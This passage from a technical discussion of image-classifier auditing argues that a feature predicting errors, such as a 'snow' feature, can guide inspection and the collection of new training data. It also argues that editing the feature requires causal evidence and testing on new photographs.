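This defence of non-causal predictors depends on their link to errors remaining stable. Suppose the snow feature fires on 200 of the owner's new photographs each month, and checks show that the classifier gets 40% of them wrong. The owner can keep using the feature while that rate stays well above the overall 10%. If the rate drops to about 10% after a change of camera or season, the feature is no longer useful for inspection, whatever its label. The owner should also use some of the 300 checks on randomly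 chosen photographs, because checking only where the feature fires can't reveal new failure modes.

Knowing that a feature predicts failure can also be enough to decide what new training data to collect. If a classifier has a high error rate on dogs in snow, its owner can add more photographs of them to the training set and measure whether the retrained classifier improves. This tests the remedy directly, whether or not the feature caused the original errors.

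The owner needs causal evidence to edit the feature or explain why the classifier fails. Even if the snow feature predicts failures accurately, the owner would need to test the edit on new photographs before switching the feature off in a working classifier. The test would need to show that the edit corrects more errors than it introduces and does better than random edits of the same size.
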